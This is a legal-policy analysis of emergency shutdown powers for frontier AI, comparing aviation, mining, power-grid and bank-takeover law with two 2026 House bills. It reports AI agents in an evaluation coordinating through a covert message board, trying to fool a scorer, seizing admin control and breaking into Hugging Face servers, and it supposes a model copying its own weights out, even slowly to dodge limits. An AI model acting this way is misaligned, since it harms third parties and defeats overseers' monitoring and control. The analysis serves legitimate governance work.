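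Congress added the five-day review in April 2000, after the FAA had grounded the airshow pilot Bob Hoover in a dispute over his medical fitness. AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"* reports that 24 people applied in the first six months and none won a stay. Judges had to assume that the FAA's allegations were true, so applicants could argue only that the alleged facts did not amount to an emergency. An AI developer would also need the right to dispute the facts, because the most likely mistake is a misread log or a false alert.

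The FAA's second power covers whole fleets. Under the U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders*, the administrator can immediately issue any order needed to meet an emergency if he "is of the opinion" that air safety requires it. He doesn't have to give notice or set an end date, but he must begin a formal proceeding about the emergency at once.

The FAA used this power against the Boeing 737 MAX after one crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people in total. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) recounts that the FAA kept saying the plane was safe while dozens of other countries grounded it. The FAA (2019) explained that it grounded the plane on March 13 because investigators had found similarities between the two crashes. Its *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) let planes already in the air land but not take off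 again.

The administrator could lawfully have acted sooner, on his opinion alone, but a low legal threshold doesn't ensure that officials act quickly. After the first crash, FAA engineers estimated that the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the flight control software, according to an internal analysis that a House committee later published. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

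The 737 MAX grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required corrective work on each plane and new pilot training before flights resumed. Airlines therefore had clear conditions to meet, unlike the owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, but the FAA did not publish even a draft of those conditions until August 2020.

### Mining and *Hodel*

A federal mine inspector can close part of a mine without first getting approval from Washington. Under the Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an "imminent danger" must order everyone out of the affected area except the people needed to remove the danger. A danger is imminent if death or serious injury is reasonably likely before anyone can correct the problem. The order lasts until the danger has passed, and the operator has 30 days to challenge it before an independent commission.

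This definition would suit AI quite well. The test is whether the harm could occur before it can be remedied, and officials can often judge that without knowing the exact odds.

Frequent orders don't guarantee safety, though. In 2009 inspectors issued 48 withdrawal orders at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, most of them for serious violations that the operator knew or should have known about. Each order covered part of the mine and ended once the operator fixed the violation. An explosion killed 29 miners there in April 2010. An AI developer could likewise fix each leak an inspector found without becoming more careful.

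Congress passed a similar law for strip mines in 1977, and it led to the main Supreme Court precedent on government action before a hearing. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act requires inspectors to halt mining immediately if it puts the public in imminent danger or threatens significant, imminent environmental harm. The operator can ask the Interior Department for temporary relief, and the department must respond within five days. The order expires after 30 days unless the department has held a hearing at or near the mine.

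Coal operators in Virginia sued, and a district judge agreed that these orders violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes away someone's property. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Marshall wrote that officials must normally hold a hearing first but may act without one in an emergency, for example to protect public health and safety. He thought the act defined danger precisely enough to control inspectors, and operators got a prompt hearing afterwards. When the operators pointed out that reviewers had overturned some of the orders, Marshall took this as evidence that the review worked.

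An AI statute with a vague trigger or a slow hearing could therefore still be unconstitutional. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but it ruled in his favor because the law did not ensure him one before the 15 days were over. It allowed a longer wait in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), up to 90 days between a bank president's suspension and a decision on it, but a grand jury had already indicted him. Under *Barchi*, a 30-day halt to a training run with a hearing on day 40 would be hard to defend.

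Whether officials must give notice before seizing property also depends on how easily it can be moved. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the Court let officials in Puerto Rico seize a yacht without warning, partly because somebody could have sailed it away. The owner was a leasing company that knew nothing of the marijuana on board. In 1993 the Court held that the government must normally give notice and a hearing before seizing a house in a forfeiture case, because a house can't be moved out of reach. Model weights are even easier to move than a yacht, while a cluster of 100,000 chips is much harder to move. A court might therefore allow officials to seize the drives holding a developer's weights without warning, but still require a hearing before they took the cluster.

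### Renewing the Campbell order

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run during a war, or when he determines that a shortage, a sudden rise in demand or "other causes" have created an emergency. He can act without notice or a hearing. In 2015 Congress added a 90-day limit, but only for orders that may conflict with environmental law. He can renew those orders for another 90 days whenever he finds it necessary, and the statute doesn't limit the number of renewals.

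The Energy Department has mostly used its emergency power for short periods. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events since 2000 for which the department issued orders, 23 of them storms, heat waves and other weather. During a Texas heat wave in September 2023, the order applied for four hours on each of two days. The longest event before 2025 lasted almost 21 months, while a utility in Virginia built a transmission line.

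The Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on May 31, 2025, after state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved its replacement. On May 23 the Energy Department ordered it to stay open. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes this as the first such order that the department issued without a request from a utility, a state or a grid operator. The secretary has since renewed it six times, and the seventh order runs until February 12, 2027 (Planet Detroit, *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February*, 2026). If it lasts that long, the seven orders will have covered 630 days. The plant's owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*, 2026).

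The department issued similar orders for six other plants, in Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana, Colorado and Florida, and the Congressional Research Service lists all six as extended. Klass and Owen note that some of the plants could not generate electricity.

Before Michigan could go to court, it had to ask the Department of Energy to reconsider, which the U.S. Code's *Review of orders* requires objectors to do within 30 days. The department's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) answered objections to the second Campbell order in January 2026, two months after that order had expired. Michigan filed its case against the first order in July 2025, and the order expired the next month, which would normally have ended the case. But courts make an exception for disputes that keep recurring and keep expiring before a judge can decide them, and both sides asked the judges to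 apply it, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled on September 11, 2026, more than a year after the first order had expired. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), Judge Pillard wrote that section 202(c) requires a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate action by the department rather than the states. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*, the department had shown only the "mere possibility" of a shortfall, without saying how severe or likely it was, or when and where it might happen. The court struck down the order. *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) quotes the court's warning that the department's reading of "emergency"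 invited "frequent federal interventions".

The ruling did not close the plant. Each renewal was a separate order, and most of the other challenges had been on hold until this decision. On October 26 the department asked for a rehearing, and an appeals court ruling generally does not take formal effect while such a request is pending. The secretary issued the seventh order on November 13.

The department has a serious argument for acting early. Demand for electricity is rising, partly because of data centers, and a closed plant can't be brought back in time once blackouts begin. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that keeping such plants available had prevented blackouts and probably saved lives, according to Headwaters Wire's *Energy Department orders Michigan coal plant available to meet emergency through February* (2026). But the danger he describes will last for years, and states have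 procedures for planning for it. Under the department's own 1981 regulations, utilities are supposed to solve long-term problems themselves.

The one benefit of the 90-day limit was that it made the secretary publish a new finding with each renewal. It did nothing to end the orders, and it made them harder to review because each one expired before a court could reach it. Like the yearly renewal of national emergencies, the limit was mostly a paperwork requirement, because the official it was meant to restrain could renew the orders. The FRONTIER Act would also use 90-day orders. Repeated renewals would hurt an AI developer more than a power plant's owner, because a frontier model that had sat idle for 630 days would be obsolete.

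A better statute would have someone else, such as a court, decide on renewals, or would cap the orders' combined length. It could also let a challenge to the first order cover every renewal automatically, so that the developer didn't have to start again every three months. Two pending bills would amend section 202(c). The Energy Bills Relief Act would apply the 90-day limit to all orders, but this would not have helped Michigan, where the limit already seemed to apply. The No Big Fossil Bailouts on Your Power Bill Act would let the department delay a plant's retirement only if the grid operator asked, which would have prevented the first Campbell order.

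The court's reasoning is also a reason to define "emergency" in an AI law. Officials could satisfy Pillard's standard if model weights were leaving a data center that afternoon. A general concern that models were becoming too capable would probably fail it, however well founded, because officials could not say when the harm would come or how likely it was.

### How the FDIC takes over a bank

Bank receivership is the best existing model for government custody of an AI developer. When a bank fails, its chartering agency closes it and appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. The FDIC immediately acquires the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers. It can run the bank, sell it or cancel many of its contracts. It usually arrives on a Friday and reopens the branches under a new owner on Monday. More than 500 banks have failed since the start of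 2008, so its staff are experienced.

Regulators can close a bank for several reasons, including insolvency and hiding its books from examiners. The most mechanical trigger depends on capital, which absorbs a bank's losses. Once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets or less, its regulator has 90 days to put the FDIC in charge, unless the regulator and the FDIC agree in writing that something else would work better. That decision expires after another 90 days. If the bank is still at or below 2 percent after roughly nine months, the law generally requires a receiver. Congress adopted these rules in 1991, after regulators had let failing savings institutions stay open while their losses grew. Unlike these rules, section 202(c) doesn't require a second agency to agree to each extension or set a point at which extensions must end.

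The weekend takeover depends on months of earlier work. Banks file detailed financial reports every quarter, and examiners visit regularly. As a bank weakens, FDIC staff study its books and quietly invite bids from other banks. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the FDIC had no time for this. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and California regulators closed the bank the next morning, before the FDIC had found a buyer. The FDIC still had a temporary bank running by Monday and sold most of the business within three weeks. A Federal Reserve review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, and that supervisors had not forced it to fix its problems quickly enough.

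The owners of a seized bank have few remedies. The Supreme Court held in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947) that officials could take over a savings institution without a prior hearing, because a public investigation might destroy its customers' confidence. Under federal law, a bank generally has 30 days to sue for the receiver's removal, and courts can rarely restrain the receiver in the meantime. Such suits seldom succeed. In 1990, after a trial, a federal judge in Kansas ordered the removal of the conservator running Franklin Savings, but an appeals court reversed him because he should have reviewed the regulator's record instead of holding one. Shareholders come last when the FDIC pays claims and usually get nothing.

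The FDIC takes control of the institution and not just its property, which would also be useful with an AI developer. Officials who seized a developer's drives might not have the passwords or know which copies mattered. Someone with the chief executive's powers could tell the engineers to stop the run and show where the checkpoints were. A conservator would be more suitable than a receiver, because conservatorship is meant to be temporary and can end with the owners back in charge. Engineers might resign instead of cooperating, however, and if the weights had already been copied, a conservator would have no remedy comparable to deposit insurance, because nobody can make them secret again.

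### What regulators already have before an emergency

All four powers rely on people who were watching the industry before anything went wrong.

| Industry | Who is already watching | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | FAA offices assigned to individual airlines | Flight recorders and airworthiness standards |
| Mining | Inspectors who visit each underground mine at least four times a year | Methane in the air: crews cut power to equipment at 1 percent and leave at 1.5 percent |
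| Electricity | Grid operators who balance supply and demand around the clock | Spare generating capacity above expected peak demand |
| Banking | Examiners who visit every 12 to 18 months and work full time at the largest banks | Capital as a share of assets |
| Frontier AI | Mainly the developer's own staff and software | Nothing that developers and officials have agreed on |

Because the methane rule relies on an agreed measurement, a foreman with a meter can clear a mine in minutes without debating what "dangerous" means. No comparable measurement exists for a model's intentions. Regulators could, however, measure the amount of data leaving a cluster and require an immediate halt if an unexplained transfer exceeded a set fraction of the model's size. A model could still stay under the limit by copying itself slowly.

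Measurements help only if the law requires an emergency declaration to be based on them. Michigan's regulators and the grid operator had assessed the region's power supply and concluded that it could manage without the Campbell plant. The energy secretary was able to override them for more than a year because section 202(c) lets him decide whether an emergency exists.

Experienced staff would take an AI regulator the longest to acquire. A legislature could grant it the FDIC's powers in a few pages of statute, but very few officials have run a frontier training cluster, and developers pay people with that experience extremely well. Inspectors who worked at the developers every day would learn the systems before they had to shut one down. They might also grow too friendly with the companies. Even if they saw a problem, they might act too slowly, as supervisors did at Silicon Valley Bank.

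### The test case under these powers

None of these agencies could handle the test case today, because each power is limited to its own industry. Section 202(c) is meant to get power to people who are short of it, though an energy secretary might consider using it to cut off the cluster's electricity. The Congressional Research Service found no order since 2000 that told a generator to cut its output, let alone one that cut off a customer. Many data centers also have backup generators that could keep them running.

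If Congress created a power for AI like the one for mining, an inspector already stationed at the developer could stop both the training run and internal use of the model within the hour. The evidence would probably meet the definition of imminent danger, since the model could finish copying itself long before a hearing. The order would lapse after 30 days unless the regulator had held a hearing by then.

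An order modeled on the 737 MAX grounding would do more about the copy on the outside server, because the FAA banned a type of aircraft regardless of who owned it. A ban on running this model would bind the developer, the cluster's owner and, if the server was in the United States, the company hosting it. But an airline knows whether it owns a 737 MAX, while the host might not know the model was on its server. Officials would have to give the host a way to recognize the file, and that method might miss a fragment of the weights.

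The developer has already refused to stop, so officials might also need a conservator. The conservator could take charge of the checkpoints and end the computing job under the developer's lease, without seizing the chips from the cluster's owner. The conservator could also assert the developer's trade-secret rights to demand that the host delete the copy. Removing a company's management over one training run is drastic, so a statute could limit the conservator's authority to that model and its copies, and require a judge's approval to keep the conservator in place beyond the first few weeks.

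## The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would create an emergency power designed for AI, like those that mine inspectors and the FAA already have in their fields. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The largest AI companies would have to keep the ability to shut their models down, and the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could order them to use it.

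### Which companies and models it covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, defines an AI system as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips would pass that threshold in three weeks. A company is covered if it operates such technology, offers it to third parties through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue.

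The revenue condition could exclude the newest models. Anthropic's Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so if each model is a separate technology, the bill would not have covered Anthropic for Fable 5. Homeland Security could argue that "technology" means a whole product line. It could also settle the question by rule, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

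A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving operations that depend on it to a backup. But the bill doesn't require anyone to test the switch, and OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when the company needed it in September. The bill also excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days. A company whose switch failed during an emergency might therefore avoid a penalty by repairing it the following week.

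### Covered incidents

The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
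- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting unauthorized access to its own weights

Only one of these requires anyone to be hurt, and the last is very broad. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. If a covered model had been running that agent, an official could have called the deletion a loss of control. Any order would have to be proportionate, but a court might still find the definition too loose under *Hodel*, the strip-mining case.

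### What the secretary could order

The bill authorizes action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which "may include" any of the four things a company must be able to do. All four concern a model in use, and none mentions training. Government lawyers could argue that "may include" also permits an order to pause a training run. A judge who wanted clear authorization for so large a power would probably reject this argument, especially since the FRONTIER Act expressly covers development. Even without that power, an order to stop inference would halt reinforcement learning, but not pretraining.

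The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of how it ran), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. This would protect evidence but leave the weights on the company's machines. The bill does not authorize officials to take custody of weights or chips.

Homeland Security must verify compliance, if necessary by inspecting the site, but this duty begins only when the company confirms that it has complied. If a company ignored the order, officials would have to rely on their general power to investigate and issue subpoenas.

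The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as denied. The company can petition the D.C. Circuit for review within 60 days of the order, apparently without waiting for the secretary's answer. This is an improvement on the power-plant cases, where Michigan had to seek a rehearing before it could sue.

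These protections are still weak. The official who issued the order also reconsiders it and can deny the petition by doing nothing. The bill doesn't require the secretary to give the company written reasons, and a federal appeals court normally reviews an agency's record instead of hearing witnesses. A neutral person might therefore never hear evidence about whether the incident happened. That could be a constitutional problem under *Barry v. Barchi*, the harness-racing case.

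The order also has no expiry date, and the bill sets no test for lifting it. A company that fixed the fault on day 61 would be too late to go to court and would need the secretary's permission to restart. The secretary must report the determination, the actions ordered and the company's name to Congress "upon" issuing an order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. IEEPA requires an immediate report.

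The penalties are much tougher than those in the Defense Production Act. The maximum fine would be $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and $2 million for other violations. The larger figure is about four times the assumed daily cost of 100,000 chips. Homeland Security could impose a fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so in an emergency its faster option would be to ask the attorney general to seek an injunction. Unlike the Defense Production Act and IEEPA, the bill doesn't protect a company from lawsuits for obeying.

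### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to break into software through a specified vulnerability. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but on July 8 one of them started a message board inside Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

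Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI gave the three METR and Redwood Research investigators access to its premises over six days. About 1,200 agents used the board. They soon worked out how to generate the "flags", pieces of data that serve as proof of a break-in, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

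The counts are approximate because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the transcripts, and they described those agents as often unreliable. Their work did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. The main source on those is the company's own technical report, in which OpenAI says that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. It told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

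OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On June 27 its on-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. The responders took it offline and fixed some of the flaws, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

### Whether the bill would have applied

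*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack and the June export-control order against Anthropic. But the bill is poorly suited to the attack, and Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the published text is dated July 13, before either company had disclosed the attack.

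The main obstacle to using the power is that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concluded that an event identical to the one involving OpenAI's agents would not appear to trigger the power. The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and that the agents left theirs when they ran code on another company's servers. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still working on their test tasks, and that the bill does not define "other structured testing" and so does not require it to take place in a controlled environment.

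The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because developers have to provoke bad behavior to study it. Congress could keep that benefit by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes another obstacle, the requirement to offer the technology to third parties. The announcement attributed the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, but Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts that model's share at roughly 5 percent. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Homeland Security might argue that OpenAI was covered because of the models it sold, and that an order could then reach any other OpenAI model that cost enough to develop. The bill's text permits that reading but doesn't require it. A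 company that sold nothing while training a very capable model would be outside the bill on any reading.

Even without these obstacles, the government would have been too late. Companies have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI's report would have been due on July 12, in the middle of the break-in, if the 15 days started with the June 27 alert, or a week after the break-in ended if they started with the discovery on July 5.

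### Waiting for an incident

Lieu describes the bill as a way to slow or shut down a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". The text is narrower and requires that an incident has already occurred. A past incident leaves logs that a court can examine, and an official who must cite one will find it harder to shut down a company on a hunch. An order based on a past incident would also be more likely to meet the standard that the Campbell coal plant order failed to meet.

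Some incidents, such as the escape of a model's weights, can't be undone, so 10 deaths or $100 million in damage is a poor trigger for an emergency power. That threshold will often be met only after the worst is over, and investigators might need weeks to add up the damage. The triggers that require no harm are more useful, because a model that tampers with its monitoring may give officials some warning before it does anything worse. But officials can't count on getting that warning. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get."

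The bill already contains better wording for violations. Homeland Security can ask the attorney general to sue over one that "has occurred, is occurring, or is about to occur". If the same words applied to incidents, the secretary could act while a model was copying itself, but would still have to identify a particular event.

### Supporters, critics and prospects

The bill's supporters include the advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network. Lieu cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters favored requiring a shutdown capability, though that idea is more popular than giving an official the power to use it. He also argues that the June order against Anthropic left Washington with no graduated options. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has not focused on this bill but wants the government to have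 response powers before the next major incident. Arnold also wants mandatory reporting and more visibility into models that companies use internally, an area where H.R. 9917 is weak.

An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that a kill switch would deliberately weaken systems that need to be secure and make foreign governments wary of American AI. The security objection is overstated, because under the bill the company would control the switch and officials could only order its use. A hacker who got control of the switch could still cause a serious outage. The concern about foreign governments is stronger. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted a report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. The CyberScoop article also criticizes CISA's wide discretion and the use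 of revenue and computing power to measure risk. Revenue is an especially poor measure, since a model can be dangerous before it earns anything.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which convenes on January 3. He expects Democrats to control the House then. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reports that Lieu also plans to release a broader bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year.

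### The test case under the bill

The developer in the test case has not deployed its model. If it sells nothing else, the bill doesn't apply. If it earns $500 million a year from other models, officials could try to apply the broader reading of the coverage rule, but the developer would contest that.

The facts are otherwise close to what the drafters had in mind, because the bill's definition of loss of control covers a model that copies its own weights without permission. Officials have evidence that this happened but no proof, and the bill doesn't specify how sure the secretary must be. The developer might claim that the copying took place during "structured testing", since reinforcement learning consists of tasks that software grades. That argument would be weaker if the model copied its weights while employees were using it for ordinary work.

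An order to stop inference would end the internal use, and also the training run if it had reached reinforcement learning. The developer, which has already refused to cooperate, would keep the checkpoints and be required to preserve them. The secretary could not order the cluster's owner to cut the power, because a company that only leases out chips is not a covered company. The host of the outside server probably isn't one either. Homeland Security could subpoena the host's records to find out how much of the model it held, but could not make it delete the copy.

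If the developer defied the order, the government's best option would be to ask a federal judge for an injunction that day. The judge would then have to decide whether the bill covered an unreleased model.

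## The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One was Rep. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had negotiated an earlier draft with him. Most of the bill concerns published safety plans, audits and incident reports, but section 8 creates an emergency power. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, it would expressly let an official stop a training run, and the official would not have to wait for an incident.

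### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

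- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The Act defines an *imminent* catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this adds almost nothing to "foreseeable and material", because "present or impending" describes the risk, not the harm. If officials can foresee today that a model might help someone build a weapon in three years, the risk is already present. On this reading, the secretary could use the emergency power against any catastrophic risk.

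A developer would argue that "imminent" must have some effect, and people ordinarily use the word for something about to happen. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court relied partly on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" when it refused to apply a chemical weapons law to a woman who had put irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle, even though the law's definition literally covered them.

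Other parts of the bill support both narrow and broad readings of "imminent." An outside verifier that finds a new problem at a large developer must separately assess whether it threatens an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be pointless if every catastrophic risk were imminent. But the secretary must normally give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order, so the drafters evidently thought that some imminent risks leave time for that.

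A judge would probably require an "imminent" danger to be at least somewhat close in time, especially after the D.C. Circuit rejected the Campbell coal plant order for resting on a "mere possibility". Congress could settle this by defining the term as mining law does, where a danger is imminent if serious harm is reasonably likely before anyone can correct the problem.

The bill also doesn't specify how likely the disaster must be. The 1979 reactor shutdowns were based on odds of about 1 in 5,000 over ten weeks, and it is unclear whether the same odds of a $1 billion loss would be "material".

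Still, this is a better trigger than the Kill Switch Act's. That bill's harm trigger sets lower figures, 10 deaths or $100 million, but it applies only after the damage has happened. The FRONTIER Act covers only larger disasters, but it allows an order based on the prospect of one.

### Training runs below 10<sup>26</sup> operations

The power covers only frontier models, which the bill defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A model trained from scratch might not legally be a frontier model until its run passes that threshold.

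How long that lasts depends on the number of chips in the cluster and their speed. Suppose each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the rated peak of an Nvidia H100. A cluster of 100,000 chips would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a day and pass the threshold after 29 days. A cluster of 40,000 would take 72 days, and the same number of newer, faster chips would take less time.

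Before that point, a developer could argue that the secretary had no power over the run, because the definition refers to a model that "was trained" with the required computation and an unfinished model has not yet used that much. The government would reply that section 8 covers "development", and that the bill defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one. Congress is unlikely to have included companies that had only begun training if it meant to exclude unfinished models.

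California's frontier AI law, SB 53, deals with this by counting the computing power a developer has used "or intends to use". The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer is otherwise very similar, so a judge might take the missing words as deliberate. A simple amendment adding them would let the secretary act in the first weeks of a run, if the developer's plans showed how large the run would be.

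The gap is smaller for models built on earlier ones. The bill counts the computation in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a company that starts from an existing frontier model is covered from the first day.

Another problem is that Commerce could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out that better algorithms may let a developer reach the same capabilities with less computation. He wants Commerce to be able to lower the threshold too, and would prefer the bill to also cover any model that scores high enough on tests of dangerous capabilities.

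### What an order could restrict, and whom it would bind

The secretary could restrict a model's development and use entirely, or only for certain people, purposes or means of access. An order could let a training run continue without internet tools, for example, or limit internal use to the security team. It could also ban internal use until the company had installed particular safeguards. The June order against Anthropic had no such flexibility, so the company could comply only by cutting off everyone's access.

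Each order must name the developer and the model, describe the conduct that creates the danger, and set a timeline for compliance. It must also state the criteria for lifting the order and any corrective action that would remove the danger.

The bill does not let officials take custody of weights or chips. It lists the "storage" of a model as a possible source of catastrophic risk, but the secretary's power covers only development, deployment and internal use. If checkpoints on badly protected drives posed the danger, the secretary could require better storage as a condition of using the model, but a company willing to stop using it could leave the drives as they were.

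An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the prohibited activity. The federal rule on injunctions has similar language, which courts apply to outsiders who knowingly help someone evade a court order. A cloud provider that kept running a suspended job after receiving a copy of the emergency order would be at serious risk of violating it, though merely storing old checkpoints would probably not count as participation.

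The FRONTIER Act lacks the Defense Production Act's protection for companies that obey orders. A provider that cut off a customer to obey an order would have to rely on ordinary contract law, which generally excuses a company from doing what a government order forbids. That defense might be weaker if the order later turned out to be invalid.

Unless the secretary provides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model, including compressed ones and versions merged with other models. It also covers later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Without this rule, a developer could evade the suspension by training a near copy. The rule could also cover harmless models, because developers routinely use one model to write training material for the next. A suspension could then block a company's whole product line,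 even if the later models did not share the fault.

The civil penalty is up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The maximum is about twice the assumed daily cost of 100,000 chips. A person who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years.

### Provisional and final orders

In an emergency, the secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk. If the danger is too urgent for advance notice, the secretary must explain why in writing and promptly afterward offer the developer a chance to fix the problem. The order takes effect when the developer receives it.

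The table shows how the deadlines would work for an order served on March 1, 2027, if the developer waited as long as it could to ask for a hearing.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 1 | The developer receives the order and must comply |
| 3 | March 4 | Last day for the secretary to send the order and its basis to Congress |
| 10 | March 11 | The developer requests a hearing, on the last day allowed |
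| 40 | April 10 | Last day for the secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | April 15 | The provisional order lapses unless the secretary has issued a final order |
| 135 | July 14 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the secretary renews it |

A provisional order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision, if that comes sooner. A developer that asked for a hearing on day 1 would get a decision by day 31, and the secretary would have until day 38 to issue a final order. If the developer never asked for a hearing, the secretary could issue a final order from day 11.

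A long enough delay past the hearing deadline would let the provisional order lapse, because the secretary cannot issue a final order until the hearing decision is out. A second provisional order against the same activity would require materially different facts.

The Commerce Department holds the hearing itself, and the secretary can choose the hearing officer. The secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The NRC uses the same phrase for its immediate suspensions, where it can mean less than a 50 percent likelihood. The department must also give the developer all the information it relied on. Anthropic said it received only verbal evidence in June. The bill makes no exception for classified intelligence, so officials might have to choose between showing the company a secret report and making their case without it.

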